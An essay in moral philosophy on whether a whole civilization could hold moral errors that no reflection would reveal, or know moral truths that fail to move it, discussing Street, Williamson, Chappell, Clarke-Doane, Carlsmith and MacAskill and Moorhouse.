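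Another reply also relies on the necessity of basic moral truths. According to the standard theory of "if it were" sentences, any such sentence with an impossible first half is trivially true. If cruelty is necessarily wrong, then "If cruelty were not wrong, we would not believe that it was" is therefore true on this theory, and our belief that cruelty is wrong counts as sensitive.

This test is too easy, because someone who settled on A by tossing a coin would also pass it, provided that A is true and necessary. The Bayesian version of the worry is also unaffected, because it concerns what we don't know rather than what could have been otherwise. A fifty-digit number, for example, is either necessarily prime or necessarily not prime, but a computer that displays "prime" for every number gives us no evidence about which.

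### Explaining why we would be right

Schechter is tempted by nonnaturalist realism, but he thinks its most serious problem is explaining why our moral beliefs match the moral facts. Realists usually believe that our moral beliefs are true far more often than they would be by chance. On the nonnaturalist view, the moral facts did not cause those beliefs and the beliefs did not create the facts, so the match seems to need some other explanation. We would likewise want to know why a coin landed heads a hundred times in a row, even though any other exact sequence was equally improbable.

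Schechter separates two things a realist might try to explain. The first is how our moral thinking produces true beliefs, and a realist can plausibly answer that we implicitly rely on roughly correct principles. The second, which he thinks is much harder to explain, is how we came to rely on correct principles rather than incorrect ones.

The most promising approach looks for a third factor that explains both our moral beliefs and their truth. Schechter describes a version by David Enoch. In Enoch's account, natural selection favored traits that helped us survive and reproduce, including inclinations, and eventually moral beliefs, that promote survival. Because survival is in fact good, these beliefs tend to be true, although the moral facts had no influence on them.

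An obvious complaint is that Enoch assumes a moral claim to explain why we are reliable about moral claims. Schechter thinks this is legitimate, because the challenge was that the realist's beliefs do not fit together, and she may use any of those beliefs to show that they do. But he is dissatisfied with the third-factor explanations philosophers have developed so far.

The settlers could also offer a third-factor explanation. They would say that their founders designed them to seek intense happiness, and that intense happiness is what makes a future good, so it is no surprise that their beliefs about good futures are true. This explanation has the same form as Enoch's and fits everything else they believe. It fails only because its moral premise leaves out length and variety, and they have no reason to suspect that premise. Some realists, such as Richard Chappell, think that we may rule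 out absurd values from the start, but B isn't absurd. A third-factor explanation can thus show that a moral view is consistent with an account of its own origins, but not that the view is true.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, answers Street by considering what follows if a certain normative claim is true and what follows if it is false. He argues that in each case realists can accept one side of the dilemma, so it adds nothing to their existing worries about knowledge. This may save realism, but it doesn't help anyone find out which case they are in.

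Someone who expects us to have less moral knowledge also has less to explain. If we are reliable about cruelty and promises but not about the value of variety across galaxies, then only our reliability about cruelty and promises needs explaining, and an account like Enoch's is more likely to explain that.

### Ordinary moral knowledge

Timothy Williamson thinks much of this discussion holds morality to an unfair standard. In *Good as Usual* (2025), he argues that philosophers have gone wrong by treating norms and values as exceptional and mysterious. He had argued in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021) that the default view should be that theories of meaning, knowledge and reality which work elsewhere will also work for morality, and that anyone who disagrees has the burden of proof.

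*Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* (Williamson 2022) applies this idea to knowledge. Only errors in similar cases threaten knowledge. We know that the earth is round, even though we would have thought it was flat if we had grown up in a society where everyone thought so. In the same way, a skeptic can't show that we don't know slavery is wrong by pointing out that we would have accepted it if we had grown up in a society where everyone did. Both imagined societies are too unlike our own situation for their mistakes to count against us. A situation in which we correctly believe that it is wrong to torture a political prisoner is not usually close to one in which we are mistaken about that.

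Williamson also denies that moral knowledge requires a special faculty. On hearing that someone poisoned Alex, I can judge that the poisoning was wrong in much the same way as I judge that it was premeditated. I would need the ability to recognize wrongness even if, as some philosophers think, I had to deduce that the poisoning was wrong from a general principle such as "whatever has feature D is wrong". To check that principle, I would have to imagine an act with feature D and recognize it as wrong.

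This seems right about slavery and poisoning. It is less reassuring about the choice between A and B, because Williamson is defending the moral knowledge that ordinary people have before they do any theory, and nobody has practice in recognizing a good future for a galaxy. The comparison with the flat earth is also limited, because flat-earthers have to explain away things they can see, such as ships disappearing over the horizon or the earth's round shadow crossing the moon, while the settlers have no such observations to explain.

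Williamson adds that what our words refer to depends partly on how we use them. On his view, a good interpretation of a community's moral language tends to maximize the knowledge the community expresses in it. If so, it is no coincidence that people's beliefs about what is "wrong" are often true, because a property that hardly matched their use of the word would be a poor candidate for its meaning. This explains the apparent coincidence better than the appeal to necessity does, because it gives a reason to expect true beliefs rather than false ones.

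But it may work too well for the settlers. They have called homogeneous futures "good" for a very long time, which strengthens the suspicion that B is true of what they call good. Street argued that different communities could use evaluative words for different properties, with no independent standard for judging whose use is better. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) reports Williamson's reply that both communities could still be stating truths independent of anyone's mind. Clarke-Doane agrees, but points out that the communities would still disagree about what to do. The settlers would go on making brief, similar minds, and the traveler would want them to stop. Even if both sides understood both properties perfectly, they would still have to decide which one to act on.

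### Would ideal reasoners agree?

None of this would matter much in practice if careful reflection eventually brought everyone to the same true view. In *On What Matters*, Parfit claimed that people would have similar normative beliefs if they all knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and reflected on the relevant arguments, and were free of distorting influences. If this is true, the founder and the traveler's ancestor would eventually have agreed, and perhaps one of them was under a distorting influence that nobody noticed.

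Evidence for or against such a claim is hard to find. Smyth (2019) argues in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* that we can't infer anything from actual disagreement about whether ideal reasoners would disagree, because we have no idea what they would believe. For example, if the right act is the one with the best consequences, an agent would have to know the effects of acts until the heat death of the universe to know which ones were right.

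Smyth thinks the harder problem for realists is disagreement among actual people, including the realists themselves. A realist can easily say that self-interest and prejudice have distorted most people's moral beliefs, but if she counts herself among those people, she undermines her own beliefs too. So she has to explain why her group did better than the others, and Smyth argues that the popular explanation, that the others didn't know certain non-moral facts, almost always fails. The settlers don't face this problem, because everyone they know agrees with them.

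Michael Huemer thinks history provides evidence that people converge on moral truth. Over the past few centuries, and especially the past few decades, much of the world has moved toward what he calls liberalism, which recognizes the moral equality of persons, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence. Slavery, torture and colonial rule lost support, while democracy and women's suffrage gained it. Huemer argues that this happened too quickly for biological evolution to explain, and that purely cultural explanations would require too many coincidences. He concludes that the best explanation is that people were gradually overcoming their biases and seeing that liberalism is correct.

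Nathan Cofnas offers an explanation of liberalization that doesn't appeal to moral truth, and Arvan (2021) sets it out in detail in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*. People at the bottom of hierarchies dislike mistreatment and push for a more liberal society out of self-interest. As societies become richer and less violent, their members find it easier to empathize with others, which makes them more liberal still. The same process could happen in many countries, so it need not be a coincidence if many of them become more liberal.

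Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, adds that even agreement reached by argument can have causes other than good reasons. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. Their reports of its movement differed widely at first, but converged when they had to give them in front of a group. Hassan also considers Nietzsche's idea that equality spreads because it protects the weak. A value that serves a social function may keep spreading into new areas as people find better ways to serve it, which would explain why moral change seems to have a direction.

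Huemer replies in advance that if disagreement would be evidence against realism, agreement must be evidence for it. Hassan rejects this symmetry. As a matter of probability, Huemer is right that agreement must then be some evidence for realism, but the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose that convergence has an 80% chance if realism is true and a 70% chance if it is false, because self-interest and conformity would probably produce it anyway. Someone who initially gave realism a 50% chance would then raise that to about 53% on seeing convergence, but lower it to 40% on seeing none. Convergence is therefore weaker evidence for realism the more plausible Cofnas's and Hassan's explanations of it are.

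Arvan accepts that Cofnas's story defeats Huemer's argument for moral facts that do not depend on anyone's aims. He thinks it supports a different theory, in which moral facts are facts about how people can best achieve their aims in the long run. Arvan calls this a kind of realism, but it makes moral truth depend on what people want, and the settlers already have what they want. The process Cofnas describes would not help them either, because it depends on people who resent how others treat them, and everyone in the settled civilization is content.

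### Longer reflection

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to doubt that humanity is close to agreement about what makes a future good, even though people with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing about what they are for. Someone who thinks pleasure is what matters and someone who thinks satisfied preferences are what matters will both want to cure malaria. But with enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in beings who have hardly any preferences, and the second would see little value in that.

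Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it looks. We judge it by modern values, and values have trivially moved toward the ones people hold now. By other standards the record is mixed. On total utilitarianism, which says to maximize total wellbeing, the shift to small families may have been a great loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Even if the progress was real, its causes may not last. For instance, if liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, they may stop spreading once human labor has no economic value.

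Most people have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture reflection as at least partly a random walk through the space of possible views, and they compare people to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten meters the walkers must still be close together, but after a hundred miles, slight differences in direction will have taken them far apart.

A simple model shows what this picture assumes. Suppose that each step of reflection moves a thinker one unit in a random direction. Two thinkers who start together are typically about √(2n) units apart after n steps, which is roughly 4.5 units after ten steps and 1,400 after a million. Now suppose that each step also closes 1% of the remaining distance to the truth. The two thinkers then stay about 10 units apart, and each about 7 units from the truth, however long they continue.

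Even a weak pull toward the truth would therefore prevent wide divergence, so the random walk is a reason for pessimism only if there is no such pull. Street and her critics were arguing about whether there is one. A pull toward an attractive mistake would gather the thinkers just as tightly around that mistake, which may be what happened to the settlers.

Thinkers more capable than humans might be better at moral reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our best philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. Superintelligent AI systems, which would reason far better than any human, could introduce arguments that no person would ever have thought of. They might also let everyone run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years and starting from a different place.

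Such advice would be very good at removing factual mistakes and what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "transparent" errors in reasoning, which people recognize as soon as someone points them out. If these mistakes cause most moral disagreement, it should largely disappear. But the founder and the traveler's ancestor made neither kind of mistake. If an adviser asked each of them which revision she would accept on reflection, they would give different answers, and the adviser could help each of them develop a more sophisticated version of the view she already held. People may also choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, as politicians do. A superintelligent adviser might still find a premise that both of them accept and that settles the matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreement on the truth is more likely if realism is true, though far from certain.

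### Unnoticed catastrophes

The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that our society is probably taking part in a moral catastrophe without recognizing it. He means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. The settled civilization may not fit this description, since the settlers may have done nothing wrong. But if societies usually make grave moral mistakes without noticing, errors like the settlers' seem more likely.

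Williams's "inductive worry" is based on the fact that almost every past society had terrible moral blind spots. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Many people who did such things sincerely believed they were right. We are as confident in our values as they were in theirs, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to get everything right, particularly since our parents' generation did not.

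His "disjunctive worry" does not depend on history. There are many ways to be catastrophically wrong, for example about animals, abortion, prisons, global poverty or the interests of future generations, and avoiding one mistake can mean making the opposite one. If we are 95% confident on each of fifteen independent questions that our practices are not catastrophic, the chance that we are right about all fifteen is 0.95^15, or about 46%.

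The chance of avoiding every error depends on how the errors are related. If no two could occur together, it would be only 25%, because fifteen risks of 5% add up to 75%. If they all came from one underlying flaw, so that we were wrong about everything or about nothing, it would be 95%. Williams notes that some of the possible errors exclude each other, since we cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently, and that this strengthens his case. Errors that come from a shared starting point instead make a catastrophe less likely, but if one happens, it will involve many mistakes at once, and those mistakes will tend to reinforce each other.

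The inductive worry gives us good reason to think that we are making moral mistakes that later generations will condemn, but we cannot extend it in the same way to mistakes that nobody could ever recognize. We know about the Romans' errors because people eventually recognized them. Past societies may also have made moral mistakes that no amount of reflection would reveal, but our list of known errors would be the same whether they made none or thousands.

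Proofreaders face a similar problem. Suppose two of them check a book independently. One finds 30 misprints, the other finds 24, and 20 of these are the same. The first reader caught 20 of the second reader's 24, or five sixths. If she catches misprints in general at the same rate, her 30 are five sixths of the total, which comes to 36. Together they found 34, so about 2 remain. This is a reasonable estimate of the misprints they missed by chance, but if both readers believe "accomodate" is the correct spelling, the estimate leaves out every instance of it.

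The disjunctive worry avoids this problem because it starts from how confident we should be rather than from a list of past errors. Someone could add a sixteenth item for mistakes that lie beyond all reflection, but she would have to estimate its probability from arguments like Street's, about where our moral starting points come from and whether anything ties them to the truth, rather than from the historical record.

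## How the moral truth could be known and move no one

Suppose the traveler returns to the settled civilization with a proof of A that, this time, does not rest on intuitions the settlers lack. Their philosophers check every line, find no mistake and announce that good lives need length and variety. The public believes them but keeps making brief, blissful, nearly identical minds, because those are the minds people like.

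A moral truth is inert for a group of people if they could know it, fully understand it and still feel no motivation to act on it. Whether such truths could exist depends on how moral belief is connected to motivation, which philosophers have mostly studied in individuals rather than groups.

### The amoralist

People who change their minds about what is right usually change what they want to do as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic until an opponent convinces her that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting. *Internalists* about moral motivation think this connection is necessary, so nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at least a little motivated to do it. *Externalists* think it depends on human psychology, for instance on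 how widespread sympathy is, so a mind without the right desires could make the same judgment and have no motivation to act on it.

Modern internalists allow that moral motivation can lose to self-interest, depression or weakness of will. Hardly anyone now defends the much stronger view, which J. L. Mackie found in Plato, that knowledge of the Good overrides every contrary desire.

The usual test case is the amoralist, who understands moral language, sincerely judges that lying is wrong and doesn't care. If such a person is possible, simple internalism is false. Internalists reply that she must be misusing the word or using it in "inverted commas", like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows that what he did was "wrong". This reply is less plausible for another of the encyclopedia's cases, a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick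 and poor because she thinks she ought to. One day she decides she has done enough. She still sincerely thinks she ought to help, but the thought no longer moves her.

Adina Roskies argues that there are real amoralists. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, reason about moral questions as well as anyone else but often fail to act on their conclusions. Their skin also lacks the usual electrical response to emotionally charged material, which Roskies takes as a sign that they lack motivation. Her critics answer that the patients may have lost their moral concepts, may be using moral words only to report what other people consider right or wrong, or may have some motivation after all. The first two replies depend on what counts as a moral judgment, which more skin measurements can't settle.

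These patients, like psychopaths, seem indifferent specifically to morality. Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, point out that someone can judge that morality requires an act without judging that she ought to do it, all things considered. It is harder to imagine someone who makes the second judgment and feels no inclination to act. Their best candidate is a person who thinks that what she ought to do disregards everything she cares about most. She might find her duty awful and have no inclination to do it.

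The settlers who ignore the traveler's proof would all be amoralists, and some internalists who accept that a lone person could be an amoralist would deny that a whole population could be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tresan considers a version of internalism on which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. If no settler feels drawn to varied lives, then on this version no settler has the moral belief A, and they have only learned a fact about a property called "good".

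A looser version requires only that some connected moral judgments come with motivation. The settlers would pass this test, because they acted eagerly on their judgments about good futures while those judgments favored B. The looser version seems better, since it would be odd if a belief stopped being a moral one when the last person who cared about it died. But under it, a whole civilization could know A and ignore it, provided its people once cared about getting such questions right.

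### Carlsmith's helium

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether you could fully understand what you should do, all things considered, and still not be drawn to it at all. In his example, humanity proves beyond doubt that the highest good is to make as much helium as possible, but nobody can bring themselves to care. Aliens who do see the value of helium watch in horror as we waste our chances to make it by pursuing love and games instead. Carlsmith compares our condition to weakness of will, or perhaps sociopathy, in an entire species.

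He uses the case to separate three positions:

- *Externalist realism*: what you should do does not depend on what you value, and understanding it perfectly might not change what you value.
- *Internalist realism*: what you should do does not depend on what you value, but anyone who fully understood it would come to care about it.
- *Internalist anti-realism*: what you should do depends on what you value. Roughly, it is whatever you would want if you understood everything.

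Carlsmith finds internalist realism the most appealing of these and also the hardest to make sense of. One source of the difficulty is the "Humean" theory of motivation, which Faraci and McPherson explain with an analogy from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his cart, he changes what is in the cart, but if the detective's list doesn't match, she corrects the list. Desires work like the shopper's list and beliefs like the detective's. If this is right, no belief can move us unless it connects with something we already want. Someone who accepts both this theory and internalism seems forced to conclude that moral judgments are not beliefs, which would rule out moral realism. Internalist realists therefore have to explain how merely understanding a fact could give a person new desires, whatever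 she wanted before.

The other positions also have implications that are hard to accept. Internalist anti-realists have to say that a machine whose only coherent aim was to make paperclips should make them, even if that meant killing someone. Externalist realists have to accept that a person might understand everything, do what she should and never see why it was worth doing.

If the traveler really has proved A, and the settlers come to understand it fully, the positions have these consequences:

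| | What the settlers should do | What they will want to do |
|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | Make long, varied lives | Possibly what they wanted before |
| Internalist realism | Make long, varied lives | Make long, varied lives |
| Internalist anti-realism | Whatever they would want with full understanding | The same |

The last row does not fit the story. To an internalist anti-realist, B is right for the settlers because no reflection would change their minds, so the traveler's proof must contain a mistake or be about her own values. If the proof did persuade them, they would have been people who endorsed A on reflection all along.

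If internalist realism is true, the proof corrects the error, though perhaps not at once. A settler could follow every step and still not see what is good about a long life, just as someone can check a proof in geometry without seeing why the theorem is true. She might have to spend a century among long-lived people before she saw it. This makes the position hard to test, because an internalist realist can always say that a settler who remains unmoved has not fully understood.

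On externalist realism, how the settlers respond to the moral truth depends on what else they want. They want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, so they would probably behave like the dutiful helium makers Carlsmith also imagines, who make helium without seeing the point and try to raise children who will like helium. But the settlers could easily have lacked this desire.

Michael Smith argues that a good person cares directly about her friends and about justice, and that someone whose only basic moral concern is to do the right thing, whatever it is, has a "fetish". Sigrun Svavarsdottir answers that a person can have both kinds of concern, and that she may at first want to help someone because she wants to be moral, and later want to help even without that motive.

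Chappell, in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, mostly agrees with Smith but makes an exception for moral uncertainty. For example, you might know everything about the psychology of chickens and still wonder whether a happy chicken has the kind of connection to its future self that would make killing it a harm. It is then reasonable to care whether that connection matters, even though this concern is abstract. The settlers would have had the same sort of reason to care whether variety matters. If externalist realism is true, this concern, which Smith calls a "fetish", is the most obvious thing that could make them change course, whatever his objection shows about their characters.

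### Settlers who know better

Suppose that the settlers don't have this desire. Their galaxies look just as they did in the case where nobody could discover A. An observer could tell the two cases apart only by asking the settlers whether their future is about as good as it could have been. Settlers who cannot find the truth will say yes, while those who have found it and don't care will say no.

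These settlers do not have a stable moral error, because they no longer believe B. But their future is still a moral error in MacAskill's sense, because they *prefer* the wrong things. Longer reflection would not help, since they have already reached the right answer by reflecting. Changing their desires would help, but none of them wants to do that.

Internalism guarantees that people who judge that they ought to do something have some motivation to do it, but this does not fully protect a civilization from knowing the moral truth and being unmoved by it. A is a claim about which futures are better, and Faraci and McPherson set such claims aside to discuss judgments about what one ought to do. Their kind of internalism therefore allows a settler to agree that a varied future would be better, deny that she has to bring it about, and feel no pull toward it.

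Even if she feels a pull, it may be very weak. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an argument that a weak pull would be enough in a very rich society. People get less from each extra thing they buy for themselves, while the value of helping others falls more slowly, so a rich enough person with even a slight wish to do good would spend almost everything on it. Suppose that someone gets ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on herself and 0.001y from spending y on doing good. She will spend on herself until another unit of money would add only 0.001 units of satisfaction, which happens at x = 1,000. If she has 500, she gives nothing away, but if she has a million, she gives away 999,000, or 99.9%.

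MacAskill and Moorhouse give this argument limited weight. Some people might never tire of creating blissful copies of themselves or collecting galaxies. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return.

The argument fails completely for the settlers, because they want more brief, blissful minds no matter how many they already have. If a unit of resources is worth 1 to them when spent on such minds and 0.001 when spent on long, varied lives, they will spend nothing on varied lives however rich they become. A settler could feel a real twinge whenever she thought about A and never act on it.

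### Truths that people would rather not learn

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if externalism is right, a society might agree on the moral truth and not act on it, much as many of us conclude that we ought to give more to charity and then don't. If internalism is right, learning a moral truth could change what we want, so people who like their present aims may prefer not to learn it. They suggest this may be why we dislike being lectured about charity.

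In *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, Sackris (2021) considers students who read, but do not act on, Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries ought to give a great deal to famine relief. He sees little reason to think that moral judgments all have the same connection to motivation. If they don't, people in the same society might ignore some moral truths and avoid learning others.

To see how avoidance could work, suppose that the traveler leaves her proof in a sealed box. The settlers think there is a probability p that it is sound, and they know that a sound proof would make anyone who read it want to rebuild the galaxies. Judged by what they want now, rebuilding would cost them 90 units. Let v be the value they now place on living by A if A is true. Opening the box then changes their expected value by

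p × (v − 90).

This is negative whenever v is less than 90, whatever p is. A civilization with v = 50, which cares quite a lot about living by the truth, will leave the box closed whether it gives the proof a 1% or a 50% chance of being sound. If reading the proof didn't change its desires, it could open the box out of curiosity and carry on as before. So the motivating power that internalists attribute to moral belief gives the civilization its reason not to look.

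People seldom make this calculation openly, but MacAskill and Moorhouse describe more familiar ways of limiting what one might learn. People may be willing to reflect only within fixed religious or political commitments, or may refuse to follow their reflective selves at all. You might suspect, for instance, that after countless years of ethical thought you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests more weight than a stranger's, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. An argument that would convince you after a million years may not move you today, just as an argument about online privacy would not have moved a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

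An error that people protect in this way is only unnoticed, because they could discover it at any time by opening the box. It could become internally unrecognizable if they destroyed the proof or designed descendants who couldn't follow it. Avoidance also requires some suspicion of where the unwelcome truth lies. The settlers have no such suspicion, since they review B honestly and find nothing wrong with it. The sealed box is a better model of less honest civilizations, which are probably more common.

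### Absurd truths and unwelcome ones

In his blog post *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021), a reply to Carlsmith, Chappell argues that realists don't have to take the helium example seriously. Realism itself doesn't limit what the moral truth might be, but that doesn't mean the truth could be anything, because the fundamental moral truths are necessary. If we can know them at all, we know them a priori, by thinking rather than by observation. A false moral view is then possible only in the shallow sense that we may not yet know it is false. Unless we are skeptics, Chappell says, we do know that well-being matters and that helium is not the ultimate good.

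An internalist can also deny that we should devote the universe to helium, on the grounds that we would never care about it. Chappell thinks this is the wrong explanation. In his view, devoting the universe to helium would be a mistake because people matter, even for a fool who still wanted nothing else after ideal reflection.

This reply depends mostly on the claim to moral knowledge, which Williamson also defends. Necessity alone doesn't help, because the settlers can't tell from it which of A and B is impossible.

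The reply also doesn't cover less absurd views, as Chappell recognizes. He gives some credence to prioritarianism, the view that benefits to people who are worse off matter more, although he is nearly certain that he would not believe it even after ideal reflection. He thinks we should be open to such surprises and counts it in realism's favor that it allows for them. A is a reasonable view too, and it could surprise the settlers in the same way. We also can't rule out a view for being unwelcome. Singer's students may hope that he is wrong about famine relief, but they can't dismiss his conclusion as they could dismiss a duty to make helium.

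Chappell describes these surprises as mild, since the view we end up with might be close to the correct one. But views that are close to each other can recommend very different futures. A and B may agree about cruelty, promises, medicine and nearly every choice anyone on Earth has faced, and differ enormously only about what to fill galaxies with.

Prioritarianism isn't an example of an inert truth either, because Chappell's ideal self would not believe it. It is hard to find a view that we could believe on good grounds, fully understand and not care about at all. The more reasonable a moral view is, the more likely it is to connect with something we already value, as variety does for most people. Helium doesn't move us because it has nothing to do with anything we value, which is also why we are so sure that it is not the highest good. So Chappell's reply gives us some reason to think that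 no important moral truth is completely inert for us, but less reason to think that such truths will move us enough to matter. He also allows that the moral truth might baffle others, who could include the settlers.

### Whether an inert truth could matter

Someone might accept all this and still deny that the settlers lose anything by ignoring A. If they would feel nothing even after understanding it perfectly, it is hard to see what A has to do with them. Bernard Williams's account of reasons supports this. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if her existing motives could lead her to do it. If he is right, and nothing in the settlers' motives would ever lead them to make varied lives, they have no reason to make any.

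Realists usually reply that reasons do not depend on our response to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls someone a "reasons externalist" if they hold that at least some reasons lack the connection to motivation that Williams requires. A torturer who could never be brought to care about his victims seems to have such a reason to stop. Most of us think he does, and that his indifference is another fault. The example is persuasive partly because his victims care a great deal about what he does, whereas nobody in the settled civilization minds what the settlers do.

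But Williams's account, like the Access principle, concerns what agents should do rather than how good their future is. To conclude that the settlers lose nothing, the objector must also assume that nothing can be good unless understanding it could motivate someone. If "someone" can be any possible agent, this principle excludes very little, because A motivates the traveler and even helium motivates Carlsmith's aliens. If it must be every possible agent, hardly anything is good, because almost anything would leave some possible mind indifferent. The objection works only if "someone" must be the settlers themselves, and a realist has no reason to accept that.

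Shamik Dasgupta raises a different problem for realists, who think that one set of values has a special status in reality, independent of what anyone wants. Dasgupta asks why we should defer to a value because it has that status. Clarke-Doane illustrates the question with an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities use the word "tasty" for different foods, and everything the first community calls tasty contains a certain chemical element. The first community's word therefore picks out a more fundamental property, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste.

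In his comments on Williamson, Clarke-Doane develops the problem into an argument that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do. Take "ought*" to be a word that another community uses as we use "ought", but for a different property. Applied to the settlers, the argument goes like this:

1. The settlers know that they ought to make long, varied lives.
2. They also know that they ought* to make brief, similar ones.
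3. They cannot use the same galaxy for both.
4. So although they know all the relevant facts, they still have to decide whether to do what they ought to do or what they ought* to do.

Adding that the settlers ought to follow "ought" doesn't help, because they also ought* to follow "ought*". Learning which property their own word refers to wouldn't help either, since they can't work out what to build from a fact about language. Clarke-Doane stresses that his argument is not about motivation. A settler might feel strongly drawn to both kinds of future and still not have decided which to make.

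A realist could answer that moral properties are more natural than their twins, in the sense of matching reality's basic divisions. Clarke-Doane replies that if naturalness is not itself normative, it doesn't bear on what to do, as the example about taste suggests. If it is normative, it has a twin, and the settlers must choose between what is natural and what is natural*. A realist could also deny that twin properties exist. Clarke-Doane thinks the settlers would still have to decide whether to be guided by the only normative properties there are, and he quotes Simon Blackburn: "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it."

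The most direct realist answer is that knowing what you ought to do just is having settled what to do. *Explaining Practical Normativity* supports something like this when it says that part of the job of the concept of a practical "ought" is to settle conflicts in deliberation. Someone who breaks the rules of chess has made a mistake by the standards of chess, but someone who fails to do what she ought to do has simply made a mistake. Clarke-Doane asks in response what "settle" means here. If it stands for a factual relation, it has a twin as well, and the problem returns. If it expresses a commitment to act, then the commitment has settled the question rather than any fact.

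Chappell thinks that this kind of question depends on a misleading picture of moral properties. We can ask why we should care about a property if we can describe it in other terms, such as causing pleasure or containing a certain element. But on his view goodness has no other description. We can think about it directly only by thinking of it as good, so asking whether something with that property is really good is asking whether something good is good. He adds that we should respond to the ordinary features of the world that goodness marks as deserving a response, rather than to goodness itself. If A is true, the settlers should be moved by how much richer a long and varied life would be, and if they see this and feel nothing, they are failing to respond to a reason.

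This explains why the settlers cannot sensibly ask whether what is good is good. It is less clear that it answers Clarke-Doane, who grants that they really ought to make varied lives but asks whether knowing this settles what to do. But his argument doesn't support carrying on as they are. If no fact settles what to do, then the fact that they prefer brief lives doesn't settle it either. He also accepts that we know many normative truths, so he does not dispute that the settlers' future is much worse than it could have been. If a settler accepted this and asked, "So what should we do about it?", Chappell would say that she already knows, while Clarke-Doane would say that she still has to decide.

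## Theories of morality that leave no room for such error

Clarke-Doane and Chappell both allow that A could be true while every settler believed B. Many theories of morality rule this out. On these theories, the settlers' moral claims are true partly because of what the settlers feel or would think after enough reflection, so a view they would endorse forever is unlikely to be false.

### What makes a moral claim true

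On simple subjectivism, a person who calls something good is reporting that she approves of it, and her claim is true if she does. The settlers approve of brief, blissful lives, so B is true when they assert it, and A is true when the traveler asserts it. The two claims don't conflict, just as "I'm hungry" and "I'm not" don't conflict when different people say them. A settler could still be morally mistaken, but only by misjudging her own feelings. On the relativist version, the attitudes of a whole community determine whether a moral claim is true, so a lone settler who came to prefer long lives would be wrong until enough of her neighbors agreed with her.

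The simple theory makes people right about morality however confused or ignorant they are. Idealized subjectivists therefore look to what a person would prefer if she were better informed, more coherent and more imaginative. For the settlers, this seems to lead to the same result:

1. B is true for the settlers if they would prefer it after ideal reflection.
2. The settlers would go on endorsing B however long they reflected.
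3. So B is true for them.

The "ideal reflection" in step 1 may demand more than the reflection in step 2, which only has to be an improvement in the settlers' own eyes. Perhaps ideal reflection includes vividly imagining a life of a thousand years, which no settler can do. The settlers could then be wrong by the standard of better-equipped versions of themselves that they will never become. But someone has to say which kind of reflection is ideal. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a single correct way of idealizing fits badly with the usual motive for subjectivism, which is suspicion of objective correctness. If the settlers may choose their own way of reflecting, the two steps describe the same kind of reflection, and B is true for them.

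Response-dependence theorists treat value rather like color. A tomato is red if it would look red to normal observers in daylight, and an act is right if certain people, in certain conditions, would respond to it in a certain way. In the ideal-observer version, these people are fully informed, impartial and undistracted. If each community has its own ideal observers, the settlers' observers are idealized settlers, and B is presumably true again. If everyone has the same ideal observers, and they would favor long, varied lives, then A is true, and the settlers may never discover this through their own reflection. The observers could still recognize the error, since their response makes A true. So this theory can allow internally unrecognizable errors, but not absolutely unrecognizable ones.

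The observers might also disagree with each other. Suikkanen discusses a version of response-dependence on which a moral claim is true only if all the relevant judges accept it, false only if they all reject it, and otherwise neither. If the judges were split between A and B, there would be no right answer for the settlers to miss. They would be wrong to think that B was true, but the traveler would be just as wrong to think that A was.

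Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever follows from the standpoint of someone who has to decide what to do. Humean constructivists, including Street, think that very little follows from just having such a standpoint, so what is true for you depends on the values you start with. Street accepts that there could be "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose strange values fit together perfectly and who are making no mistake. The settlers would be a mild example. Kantian constructivists think that every agent is committed to the same basic principles just by being an agent. If those principles support A, the settlers are wrong, but their own standpoint commits them to A and good enough reasoning would show them this, whereas in the story no reasoning would.

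In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright introduced a notion of truth based on inquiry, which he called *superassertibility*. A claim is superassertible if someone could have a warrant for it that would survive any further scrutiny and any amount of new information. If moral truth is superassertibility, no moral truth can be beyond all inquiry. The settlers seem to have such a warrant for B, which has survived a billion years of review, but the traveler seems to have one for A. Contradictory claims can't both be true, so either the two sides mean different things, or each side's warrant fails in light of the other's. If both warrants fail, neither A nor B is superassertible, and the settlers are overconfident but haven't overlooked any truth.

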